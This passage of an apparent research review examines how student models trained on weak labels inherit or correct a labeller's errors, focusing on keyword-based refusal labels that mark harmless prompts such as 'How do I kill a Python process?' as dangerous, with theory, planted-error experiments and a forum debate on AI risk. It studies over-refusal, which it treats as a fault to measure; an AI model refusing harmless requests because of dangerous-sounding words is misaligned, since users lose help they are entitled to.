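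The theorem turns this into a bound on the student's true error in the class:

student's error ≤ *d* + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2α*v*/(1 − 2α)

Here *d* is the share of the class on which the student disagrees with its labels, and *v* is the share on which it isn't robust. The bound applies only if *d* and *v* are small enough. Without expansion, the best bound is *d* + α, because in the worst case the student disagrees with the labeller only where the labeller was right. Expansion replaces α with a smaller term, which can be negative.

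For example, suppose that the labeller wrongly marks 10% of the harmless prompts "refuse", and that the student disagrees with 10% of the labels and is robust everywhere. If *c* is 0.9, the student's error is at most 6.5%, so it has improved on its labeller. If *c* is 0.1, the bound is 18.5%, which is above the labeller's own error and so doesn't show any improvement. The bound is also loose. A student that disagrees with 10% of the labels because it has corrected every mistake has a true error of zero, but the bound is still 6.5% when *c* is 0.9.

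Keyword errors can make *c* small or large, depending on what counts as a neighbour. Suppose the labeller marks "How do I kill a Python process?" as "refuse". If the student treats paraphrases alike, the neighbours include "How do I stop a Python process?" and "How do I end a stuck Python job?". These contain no listed word and are labelled correctly, so the student is likely to correct the mistake. If the student groups prompts by wording, the neighbours are "How do I kill a Linux process?" and "How do I kill a background job?", which are also mislabelled. The mislabelled prompts then form a cluster with few links to the rest, so *c* is close to zero and the student can copy all these errors while staying perfectly robust.

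A longer word list can make the student more likely to inherit the labeller's errors, even if it adds few new ones. If the list contains "terminate" and "execute" as well as "kill", the labeller also mislabels many of the paraphrases that would have corrected its error on a harmless prompt containing "kill". A developer could check for this by paraphrasing each harmless prompt that the labeller marked "refuse" and counting how many paraphrases it marks "answer". If it marks most of them "answer", the student has many chances to learn the correct label.

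Robustness causes errors when prompts from different classes are close together. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" share most of their wording, and a student that treats them as neighbours and gives them the same label will be wrong on one of them. The student therefore needs a measure of similarity based on meaning, which has to come from its earlier training because the weak labels don't provide it.

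Earlier theories of this kind assumed that the student gives almost every prompt the same verdict as all its neighbours, which real models don't do. Lang and colleagues' theorem also holds for a student that gives most prompts the same verdict as most of their neighbours, provided that the links between neighbours don't depend on a few rare connections. They also prove that expansion can in principle be estimated from a finite sample. Finding the worst case exactly is computationally intractable, so they use a heuristic. On film reviews labelled by their two-word rule, the student corrected the labeller's mistakes in one class but not in the other, as the estimated bounds had suggested.

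### Spurious correlations and the share of look-alikes

A keyword error is an example of a spurious correlation, in which a feature accompanies the right answer in most of the data but doesn't determine it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the standard example of cows, usually photographed in pastures, and camels, usually photographed in deserts. A classifier that relies on the background does well on the majority of pictures, which are typical, and badly on the minority that are not, such as a cow on sand. For refusal, the majority would be prompts in which dangerous wording and harmful intent go together, and the minority would include look-alike prompts.

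Liu and colleagues model two data collections whose minority shares can differ. The labeller trains on a small set of true labels with minority share ℓ. It then labels a large second set with minority share *u*, and the student trains on those labels. The test data has minority share *t*, where *t* = 1/2 is a balanced test and *t* = 1 is a test with only minority cases. Both models fit a linear function on frozen features by least squares. The labeller's features thoroughly mix the useful information (the animal) with the group information (whether the background is typical), while the student's features partly separate the two.

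Both models have features good enough to learn the task perfectly from unlimited true labels. The labeller makes errors because it has few labels, with some noise in them, and its mixed-up features make it use those labels inefficiently.

The general formula depends on how similar the two models' group features are. In the simplest case they have nothing in common, and if the second data set is unlimited, the student's gain is proportional to

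(*k* − 1) + [(*t* − ℓ)² − (*u* − ℓ)²]·*D*

Here *k* − 1 is the number of group features that the labeller mixes into its representation, and *D* measures how far apart the majority and minority groups are. The first term is the student's advantage from not copying noise tied to the labeller's extra features. In the bracket, (*t* − ℓ)² comes from the labeller doing worse on test data unlike its training data. The other square is the penalty to the student for learning from labels on data unlike the labeller's training data. The gain falls with the square of the gap between *u* and ℓ.

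If *u* = ℓ, the penalty is zero and the student always gains. If the shares differ, the gain can vanish. Liu and colleagues give the example of ℓ = 0.4, *u* = 0.1 and a balanced test. The bracket is then 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the student does worse than its labeller whenever *D* > 12.5(*k* − 1). More weakly labelled data can't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount.

Suppose a refusal labeller trains on moderation data in which 2% of the prompts are look-alikes or other minority cases, and the test is balanced. If the student's prompts have the same 2% share, the bracket is 0.48² − 0, or about 0.23. If a developer worried about over-refusal raises the share to 50% but has the same labeller mark the prompts, the bracket is zero and the student loses all of that advantage. Adding look-alike prompts to the student's data could therefore reduce its gain over the labeller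 unless somebody corrects the labels.

The researchers then tested these predictions on four image classification datasets in which the label correlates with an irrelevant feature. Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 link birds or objects to backgrounds, BFFHQ links age to gender in photographs of faces, and a dataset the researchers built links cats and dogs to indoor and outdoor scenes. Minority examples, which break the correlation, made up between zero and 5% of the original training sets. The researchers paired five pretrained image models in all ten possible ways and, for each dataset, kept the pairs in which one model was reliably stronger. They froze the features and trained only the final classification layer.

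When the labeller trained on balanced data, the student gained more as its own data became more balanced. When the labeller trained on the original imbalanced data, the student gained on all four datasets when its own data was equally imbalanced, but its average gain shrank as that data became more balanced. Both results fit the theory, although the theory is about predicting numbers and the experiments used classification.

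Liu and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. After the first round of training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that gives less weight to labels it strongly disagrees with. This beat the ordinary procedure in 67 of 70 comparisons, with an average relative improvement of about 4% to 12% across datasets. On the three datasets with a well-defined worst group, accuracy on that group rose by about 21%, 4% and 8% in relative terms.

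When the labeller's training data is imbalanced and the student's is balanced, the remedy works partly because the confident subset contains fewer minority examples, which brings *u* back towards ℓ. Applied to refusal, the same step could discard many of the look-alike prompts the developer deliberately collected. The worst-group results suggest that discarding minority examples need not hurt performance on those groups, but these results come from image data.

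The theory also covers only some keyword errors. It assumes the labeller would stop making mistakes if it had enough true labels. That could describe a small language model that has seen too few harmless uses of "shoot", but not a fixed word list, which makes the same mistakes however much data there is.

### Variance and blind spots

Statisticians call these two sources of error variance and bias. Variance is the error that depends on which examples a model happened to train on, and bias is the error that remains after averaging over many possible training sets. Two labellers with the same error rate may have different amounts of each, and students inherit variance and bias differently.

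*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. At any point in training, such a model has mostly learned the directions in its feature space in which the data varies most and has barely started on the rest. A student trained on a labeller's labels copies the labeller's variance one for one in the directions it has learned. It can outperform the labeller because it heavily damps the variance in the other directions.

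With longer training, the student therefore learns more of the useful signal in the labels, but it also copies the labeller's noise in more directions. In simulations, the student's error was lowest partway through training, so stopping early helps here, as it does with random flips.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues define a labeller's blind spot as a part of the true function that its features can't express. If the student could have expressed that part, training on the labeller's output teaches it to leave the part out. This adds an error of half the squared size of the missing part, which remains even with unlimited weak labels. Suppose a labeller's features record which words appear in a prompt but not who or what would get hurt. In the linear model, a student trained on its labels leaves out the difference between killing a process and killing a person, even if it could have learned that difference.

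Their guarantee that a student will beat its labeller, given enough weak labels, assumes that the labeller has no blind spots. If the labeller can't tell harmless look-alikes from harmful prompts, this assumption fails on the look-alikes, which are the prompts that matter here.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. It studies how quickly errors fall as the amount of data grows, for models that fit a linear function on randomly chosen features with a penalty on large weights. The student's error can fall faster than the labeller's if variance dominates the labeller's error, and sometimes if bias does. In some cases, the student reaches the best possible rate even though the labeller's error doesn't shrink at all. The student can't improve on the labeller's rate if the labeller's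 settings are already optimal.

This is consistent with the result on blind spots. In the setting of Wu, Chen and colleagues, the labeller and the student draw their random features from the same source, so the labeller's bias comes from having too few features or a badly chosen penalty. A student with more features or a better penalty can make up for some of that bias. Their analysis doesn't cover a labeller whose features leave out a distinction by construction, as a word list's do.

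Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, likewise prove that a student can compensate for a labeller that overfits because its penalty on large weights is too small. They also study a nonlinear model in which some features of the task are easy to learn and others hard. The student can learn the easy, task-specific features from the labeller and rely on its own broader pretraining for the hard ones, which the labeller never captures. A student could similarly learn from crude refusal labels that the task is about danger, and use what it already knows to decide which prompts are dangerous. But the easy features in their model are useful, whereas a student trained on refusal labels could easily learn the wrong feature, such as the presence of a dangerous-sounding word.

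### Students strong enough to copy everything

These results suggest that weak-to-strong generalization could fail if the student is strong enough. In Li and Cai's identity, giving the student more features lowers its floor A but also makes it inherit more of the labeller's error. Once A reaches zero, more features can't reduce the student's error and may increase it. A student that can represent every function has no *e*ₒᵤₜ to filter out. With enough weak labels and training, it should reproduce its labeller's labels, including the mistakes.

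How soon a student learns its labeller's errors depends on how hard the labeller is to imitate. A model with more parameters can't necessarily represent everything a smaller model can. A small language model's odd verdicts may come from thousands of small quirks, and a student would need a lot of spare capacity and many labels to imitate them all. A word list is a much simpler function, which any modern language model can represent. If this argument is right, students will learn keyword errors long before they learn a small model's finer mistakes.

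However, a student that can copy its labeller doesn't necessarily do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) constructs a classification problem in which the labeller is barely better than a coin flip, the student could represent the labeller perfectly, and the student fits every training label. The student's accuracy on new examples still approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels, but is no better than guessing if it has too few.

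This works because the student has many more features than training examples, so countless functions fit the labels, and training picks the one with the smallest weights. The feature that determines the true answer is stronger in the student's representation than in the labeller's, so the student needs only a small weight to use it. The student fits the errors with tiny weights on a great many faint features, which have little effect on new examples. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Wu and Sahai regard independent label noise, which a student usually can't represent, as the easier case, so they designed the problem to let the student imitate its labeller.

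Their result shows that learning depends on how easily the student can use a feature, as well as on whether it can represent it. A student whose pretraining makes harmful intent stand out more than individual words may learn intent from labels that a word list produced. But a word list differs from the labeller in their model, whose mistakes are spread over a great many directions, each contributing little to the error. A word list concentrates its mistakes on a few words, which are likely to be prominent in the student's representation. If the student can use "kill" as easily as harmful intent, a preference for small weights doesn't favour the right answer.

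### How well the assumptions fit language models

Apart from the work of Lang and colleagues, most of these theories concern students that fit a linear function on fixed features, usually with squared loss. Some safety classifiers nearly match this setup, because the developer freezes a pretrained language model and trains only a final layer to separate "refuse" from "answer". The main difference is that these classifiers normally use cross-entropy loss, and the worked example shows that the choice of loss can determine whether the student learns a keyword error.

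Companies usually train chatbots by changing all of the model's weights, but Wu and Sahai, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues, argue that linear models can still approximate this training. If the weights move only a little during fine-tuning, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to the weights. Wu, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this approximately describes the fine-tuning of language models. The approximation is most plausible for short training with small steps, and least plausible for long training that reshapes the model's internal representation.

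Li and Cai say their identity covers linear layers on frozen features and gradient descent from zero that stops early, but only if the stopping time and other settings don't depend on the labels. Developers routinely break this condition by choosing those settings based on how training went on the labels they have. Fine-tuning the whole network also breaks the identity, because it isn't linear in the labels.

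When features can change, the student's error could be larger or smaller than the frozen-feature theories predict. In the worked example, a student with separate features for harm and the listed words answered the 500 mislabelled prompts under squared loss. Fine-tuning the whole model could create a feature for the combination of the two, because that would reduce training loss, and the student would then refuse all 500. Fine-tuning could also sharpen the model's representation of harmful intent, making the right rule easier to learn. The theories don't settle which effect is larger.

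The expansion theorem avoids these assumptions because it applies to any classifier and counts wrong verdicts directly. However, someone has to specify the neighbourhoods, and the theorem is informative only if the student treats neighbours alike. For refusal, a developer can test this by giving the student paraphrases of a harmless question with and without a dangerous-sounding word and checking whether its verdict changes.

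## Experiments that plant different errors at the same error rate

Theories of weak-to-strong training predict that a student copies the errors it can easily represent and averages out the rest. Testing this requires labellers that make equally many mistakes of different kinds, so that any difference between the students comes from the kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues published the first such experiments in December 2023, in an appendix to the paper that introduced weak-to-strong generalization. Their main experiments used small language models as labellers, but in the appendix they wrote artificial labels, which let them choose where the errors fell. None of their tasks involved refusal.

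### Copyable errors, random flips and a mixture

The simplest experiment used SciQ, a collection of science questions that Burns and colleagues had turned into a task with two possible answers. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of such numbers. The labeller was a probe that used only the first *k* numbers, and the student was a probe that used more of them. Such a student can reproduce its labeller exactly, including every mistake, by giving the extra numbers zero weight.

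The labeller trained on true labels for 10,000 questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student was barely more accurate than its labeller. On test questions it also agreed with the labeller much more often than the labeller was right, so it must have repeated some of the labeller's mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the student had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

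Burns and colleagues then replaced the labeller's labels with the true labels, flipping these at random until their accuracy matched the labeller's. The student trained on them was substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. Because the flips were random, nothing in the activations predicted which labels were wrong.

The third version combined the two. Burns and colleagues took the labels from a probe that used 300 numbers and randomly flipped varying fractions of them. A student that used the full list of numbers recovered roughly the probe's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones in a single training run.

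An invented example shows how a student can score well on weak-to-strong generalization while still copying its supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose the 300-number probe is right 70% of the time and a student trained on true labels would reach 80%. Randomly flipping 20% of the probe's labels lowers their accuracy to 62%, since some flips correct a mistake. A student that reaches 70% after training on these labels has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 8/18, or 0.44, which looks respectable, but it may have copied all of the probe's systematic errors. If a developer's refusal labels contain both keyword false positives and random slips, a good PGR could likewise come entirely from correcting the slips.

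This is the most direct evidence that one student treats the two kinds of error differently, but it comes from one dataset and from classifiers on frozen activations, although Burns and colleagues found similar overall trends for linear probes and full fine-tuning on their language tasks. The copyable errors also came from a labeller that lacked some of the student's information, whereas a keyword list makes errors because its rule is crude.

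### Six error patterns

A second experiment came closer to testing surface cues. For each of several language datasets, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from an ordinary weak model. For the other five, they flipped as many of the true labels as the weak model got wrong, using a different rule for each set to choose which ones.

| Error pattern | Prompts with wrong labels | Rough equivalent for refusal |
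|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Those a small model gets wrong | A small moderation model's mistakes |
| Random | Any, by chance | An annotator hitting the wrong key |
| Longest prompt | The longest, by number of characters | A labeller thrown off by long requests |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest, by number of characters | A labeller thrown off by terse requests |
| Strong model unsure | Those a strong model trained on true labels is least confident about | Errors on borderline requests |
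| Strong model sure | Those the same strong model is most confidently right about | Errors on requests that are easy to judge |

The PGR varied widely between the patterns, even though all six sets of labels were equally accurate. Students trained on the weak model's labels often improved for a while and then began to copy its mistakes. With errors on the longest prompts, they started copying the errors much sooner. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the correct labels without learning which ones had been flipped.

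How quickly students learn the errors matters because a developer can stop training early. On the ordinary weak labels, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment, judged by true labels, raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked raised it by only about 5 points. If students learn a surface rule almost at once, a developer has little time to stop before they do, and can't use weak labels with the same errors to tell when that time has passed.

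Prompt length is the closest equivalent to a dangerous-sounding word in these experiments, because it is a surface cue that a language model can easily detect. If the weak model is wrong on 30% of prompts, the longest 30% are all mislabeled, so a student can use length to find this large mislabeled group.

The length errors reverse the true label on long prompts, so "yes" becomes "no" and "no" becomes "yes". To copy them, a student has to combine the true label with the prompt's length in a way that a weighted sum can't express. If a keyword list marks every harmful prompt correctly, a student can copy its false positives with the rule "refuse if the prompt is harmful or contains a listed word", which a weighted sum can express. Keyword false positives should therefore be at least as easy for students to copy as errors on long prompts, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

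Keyword errors also resemble the last row of the table. A strong model trained on correct refusal labels would probably answer "How do I kill a Python process?" with great confidence, so the student may be less likely to learn the wrong label there than on a borderline question. Burns and colleagues didn't test an error pattern that combined a surface cue with questions that are easy for the strong model, so their results don't show whether the cue or the easiness of the question has the stronger effect.

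### Putting the label in the prompt

Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when the weak labels are trivial to copy. They ended every prompt with the weak model's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could match its training labels by repeating the verdict.

Adding the sentence to the same tasks lowered average PGR from about 0.2 to 0.002 (± 0.003), so the students had in effect become copies of their labeller. An extra training term that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the unmodified tasks, but only to 0.046 (± 0.108) with the verdict in the prompt.

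A keyword labeller's verdict depends on words in the prompt, so the student always has most of what it needs to predict the label. It still has to learn which words trigger the labeller. After that, predicting the label for a harmless prompt is little harder than reading the added sentence. However, the sentence disclosed the labeller's verdict on every prompt, and a dangerous word may appear in only a small share of them. A student might therefore lose very little accuracy on its training labels by ignoring the word, whereas it would have lost a great deal by ignoring the sentence.

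### Later tests at equal error rates

No published study up to December 2026 appears to have rerun these experiments directly. Liu and colleagues, for example, varied how balanced their image data was but didn't control which errors their trained labellers made. In the closest recent parallel, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) at Intel fine-tuned a model called Laya that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a customer's complaint. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training messages. Trained on the original labels, Laya was right on 86.9% of 1,065 test messages.

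Khan and Misri then replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones in two ways. One version picked each wrong label at random from the other options, and the other always used the option that earlier models had most often confused with the right one. The random errors lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and the confusable ones by 7.4. Both sets of training labels were about 80% accurate. The model trained on random errors closed roughly half the gap between that figure and the accuracy of the model trained on clean labels, while the model trained on confusable errors was about as accurate as its labels.

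Each of these results comes from one training run. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options partly by looking at the test messages, which could exaggerate the damage, and they didn't try concentrating the wrong labels on an option that was easy to tell apart. The results for random errors matched the theory in one respect. Random errors in 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Errors in 40% lowered it by 8.7 points, so the student was still right on about 78% of messages after training on labels that were only 60% correct.

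However, both of Khan and Misri's versions are random flips by the definitions used for refusal labels, because the chance of an error didn't depend on the wording of the message. The confusable version shows that flips can do more harm when the wrong labels agree with each other, which is a milder form of the problem that a keyword list creates. The confusable version may also be more realistic. Khan and Misri had a second language model label the test messages, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on questions with a choice of named options, the second model chose the same confusable option used for the planted errors.

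Other evidence comes from errors that language models actually make, where the error rate is not held fixed. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies models that find the names of people, places and other things in text. It reports how often a smaller model trained on a large language model's labels made test errors where the large model had also gone wrong. This was the case for about 79% of the names the smaller model missed, 81% of those it marked with the wrong boundaries, 63% of those it invented and 55% of those it put in the wrong category.

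The differences suggest that students inherit some kinds of error more than others, but they don't prove copying. Both models could independently miss a name that is hard to spot. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the researcher decides where they fall.

### Biased labels that did little damage

Earlier planted-error experiments seem to point the other way. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed number of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still recognized about 91% of test digits after training with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Because random labels are sometimes right by chance, about 11% of the training labels were correct, compared with 10% if all of them had been random.

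Because real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly, Rolnick and colleagues also tried biased labels, in which some wrong digits were more common than others. They used 20 noisy labels for every clean one. In one version, the more common wrong digits were the ones most easily confused with the right digit, and in another they were the least easily confused. The bias ranged from zero, with errors spread evenly, to a maximum at which the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread errors until the bias was almost at its maximum.

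Rolnick and colleagues also found that errors biased towards confusable digits did slightly less damage than errors biased towards random digits, whereas Khan and Misri's confusable labels did much more damage than evenly spread ones. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Rolnick and colleagues' network needed 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 noisy labels per clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Khan and Misri had fewer than 3,000 labels in total, spread over nine kinds of message.

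People on the forum LessWrong disputed what the result implies about AI risk. In the post *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist asks why networks that tolerate so many bad labels on digits would be badly misled by biased human ratings. Commenters answered with an argument by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people who rate an AI system's behaviour make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the model that best predicts their ratings has learned those errors too. His larger point is that a very powerful system trained this way would be deadly, but only the claim that students learn predictable errors matters for the refusal question.

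One commenter pointed out that Rolnick and colleagues had always kept the right digit at least as common as any wrong one. When the most common wrong digit became as common as the right one, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%, as one would expect from a network choosing between two equally common labels. On this reading, the experiment supports Yudkowsky, because the network learned the most common label and would have learned the wrong one if that had been more common.

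The commenter on the other side replied that mislabelling a digit often, though less than half the time, is already a predictable error. If networks learn such errors, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the bias grew, but it didn't. The response was that accuracy counts only the network's top choice. A network trained on images of the digit 1, of which 20% have the label 7, can learn to give 7 a probability of 20% and still name the right digit every time, so an accuracy score can't detect the error.

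Both sides accepted that a network learns the majority label, as the theory of noisy labels predicts for the cases that the network can tell apart. They disagreed about whether a minority error counts as one that the network should have learned. The experiment by Rolnick and colleagues can't settle what happens with keyword errors, because its errors depended on the digit but not on the image. A closer equivalent would be to label as 7 every 1 written with a long upper stroke. Most 1s would still have the right label, but every 1 with the stroke would have the wrong one, so a network that can recognize the stroke could lower its training loss by learning the exception.

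The biased errors in these experiments have no counterpart when the only labels are "refuse" and "answer", because each prompt has only one possible wrong label. At a given error rate, the errors can differ only in which prompts are mislabeled.

### Larger students and shared mistakes

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues measured how often a student gave the same answer as the weak model that had labelled its data. Agreement was higher than the labeller's accuracy across all their tasks and model sizes, so students did repeat some errors. For example, if a labeller is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it on 80% of questions, they must share mistakes on at least 10% of questions.

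Larger students, however, consistently agreed with their labeller's errors less than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because they trained all the students to match the labels without stopping early, and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. They suggest that it may be hard for a pretrained model to fit the mistakes of another, smaller pretrained model, at least with limited data. Other researchers had reported a similar result when training one model to imitate another, even when the imitator had ample capacity.

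On tasks with two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong labeller is right, so agreeing less with the labeller's errors is the same as being more accurate on the questions the labeller got wrong. Larger students would improve on those questions simply because they know more. Their lower agreement with the labeller's errors shows that this extra knowledge outweighed any extra skill at copying, but not how much copying remained.

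The same difficulty came up in the LessWrong discussion. One commenter estimated from the published graphs that a typical weak labeller was right on about 60% of questions. The student got about 10% of those questions wrong and repeated the labeller's mistake on about 70% of the others. By these figures, the student was wrong on 34% of all questions, and the commenter attributed 28 of those 34 points to copying. Another commenter replied that some of these questions were simply difficult, and that a student trained on true labels would also have missed some of them. A fair test would compare the student's mistakes, question by question, with those of the same model trained on true labels.

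The planted errors help reconcile the two sets of results. Students quickly learned errors that followed one simple rule, "wrong on long prompts", but took longer to learn a small model's scattered mistakes. Burns and colleagues conclude that students generalize better when the labeller's errors are hard to imitate. Evidence that larger students avoid copying a small model's mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they will avoid copying a keyword list's.

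Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic about future models. Their student models were not trained to imitate small models during pretraining, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a model could easily reproduce human labellers' judgments, including the wrong ones. If its pretraining data included a lot of text about overcautious moderation, it may already be able to predict which harmless questions an overcautious annotator will mark "refuse".

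A student may also share its labeller's errors before training starts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For two-way choices their score reduces to

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

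Here, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and they share 55% of their mistakes instead of the 10% expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues paired four small labellers with three larger students on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks. They measured how similar each pair was before the student saw any weak labels, then recorded how much the student improved. Students gained less from labellers more similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Accuracy differences explain part of this, because a student gains more from a labeller that is well ahead of it. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. Goel and colleagues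 note that this is a correlation and that nobody has yet found a way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

They also split the test questions by which models answered them correctly. On questions that the labeller got wrong but the larger model got right after training on true labels, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. Better labels would have helped it on the rest. On questions that only the labeller got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which suggests that it also learned something new from the labeller.

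Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this carries over to refusal, a newer labeller might make fewer mistakes, but the student might also be less likely to correct those that remain. For example, if both models already tend to treat "kill" as a sign of danger, the student doesn't need to learn this error from the wrong labels, and its own knowledge doesn't counteract them. Two of the planted-error experiments come close to this case. Burns and colleagues put some errors on the questions that the strong model was least sure about, and Khan and Misri used the options that their own models already tended to confuse with the right one. But neither experiment used errors that followed a surface cue such as a dangerous-sounding word.

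## Experiments with labels written by keyword rules

Researchers have long used keyword rules to label training data with little manual work. A researcher lists a few words for each class, a program assigns each text the class whose words appear in it, and a classifier trains on the resulting labels. This method is known as weak supervision. Every labeling error is tied to the listed words, because the program uses nothing else to assign a class.

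*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) gives examples of keyword rules mislabelling posts to internet discussion groups. The word "windows" gives a post the label "Computer", even when a driver is praising a car's power windows. The word "circuit" gives the label "Science" to a post about a circuit judge's order at an abortion protest. A refusal labeller makes the same kind of error when it marks "How do I kill a Python process?" as dangerous because of the word "kill".

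Topic rules aren't an exact parallel for refusal word lists because they usually leave a text without a listed word unlabelled, and the student never trains on it. A refusal word list has to label such a prompt "answer", so the refusal student sees many correctly labelled harmless prompts, which could help it correct the list's mistakes. But prompts with listed words all get one label and the rest get the other, which could make the list easier to learn.

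### A rule made of two words

Lang and colleagues measured what two different student models learned from their rule, which labels a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appears in it more often. The rule labeled only about 6% of the 25,000 training reviews.

Both students were simple classifiers. One received only word counts, and the other received the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The table gives the percentage of test reviews each classified correctly.

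| Classifier | Negative, with a listed word | Positive, with a listed word | Negative, other | Positive, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 89.5 | 67.1 | no label | no label |
| Student with word counts | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Student with SentenceBERT | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 |

The word-count student copied the rule exactly and classified all remaining reviews as negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. It had learned enough about sentiment from labels based on two words to classify reviews that contained neither word.

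However, Lang and colleagues found that this student corrected the rule's mistakes unevenly. On negative reviews with a listed word, its error rate was less than half the rule's. On positive ones, it improved on the rule by only 2 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (4.6 points), and was still wrong on nearly a third. Some of these reviews may be hard for any such classifier, since a positive review that uses "horrible" probably contains other harsh language. A refusal student might have similar trouble with harmless questions about violent video games.

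### Word lists compared with random flips

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, whose BERT classifier performed well despite randomly flipped news labels, also trained on labels assigned using word lists. They used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two widely spoken African languages. One rule assigned the label "Africa" using a list of African countries and their capitals. People had also labelled the headlines by hand, so the researchers knew which of the rules' labels were wrong.

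| Texts | Source of errors | Classes | Training texts | Wrong labels | Accuracy after training on true labels | Accuracy after training on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news (AG-News) | Random flips | 4 | 108,000 | 70% | 94.4% | 85.5% |
| English film reviews (IMDB) | Random flips | 2 | 21,246 | 40% | 94.0% | 85.9% |
| Yorùbá headlines | Word lists | 7 | 1,340 | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% |
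| Hausa headlines | Word lists | 5 | 2,045 | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% |

The English students were far more accurate than their labels, with a performance gap recovered of about 0.86 on the news and 0.76 on the reviews. The Hausa and Yorùbá students were slightly less accurate than their labels. Early stopping didn't fix this, and choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of noisy ones changed accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on average.

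These results can't show that the word lists caused the difference. The African datasets were much smaller, their texts averaged only 10 to 13 words, and they needed a multilingual version of BERT. In the Hausa data, most headlines labelled "nigeria" belonged to another class, often politics, which would have misled any student that follows the majority label. Random flips with the same uneven pattern might have done as much harm. The Yorùbá labels are better evidence, because the right label was the most common one in every class and the student still gained nothing.

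Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe (2021), in *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling*, avoided most of these problems by adding both kinds of error to the same English news dataset. They used a small neural network that reads a text word by word. It was 92.5% accurate when trained on clean labels and 91.3% accurate when trained with 20% of the labels changed at random. When they instead corrupted the labels of articles containing "AP" or "Reuters" (two news agencies), which affected 18.6% of the labels, accuracy fell to 75.7%.

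The size of the drop suggests that the network learned the two names and got nearly every article containing them wrong. If it had kept its 92.5% accuracy on the other 81.4% of articles and failed on all the rest, it would have scored about 75.3%. Stopping early didn't help much, since its accuracy at the end of training was only 0.4 points below its best.

Other patterns did less damage. Garg and colleagues also used TREC, a set of about 5,000 training questions sorted by the kind of answer they need. When they corrupted the labels of the longest questions, accuracy was close to that with random errors, at 82.4% versus 79.6% when 40% of the labels were wrong. If the network had learned to treat long questions differently, its accuracy should have been far lower. Burns and colleagues' much larger language models quickly learned a similar length pattern, so the same kind of error may be systematic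 for one student and effectively random for another.

Errors confined to questions starting with "How" or "What" fell in between. They were no worse than random errors at a 10% rate but clearly worse at 20%, where accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 89.4% for random errors. This fits the theory that a student starts to copy errors once they make up most of the labels in a group it can recognise. Many questions start with these words, so a 10% error rate would leave most of them correctly labelled.

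### Finding wrong labels by their loss

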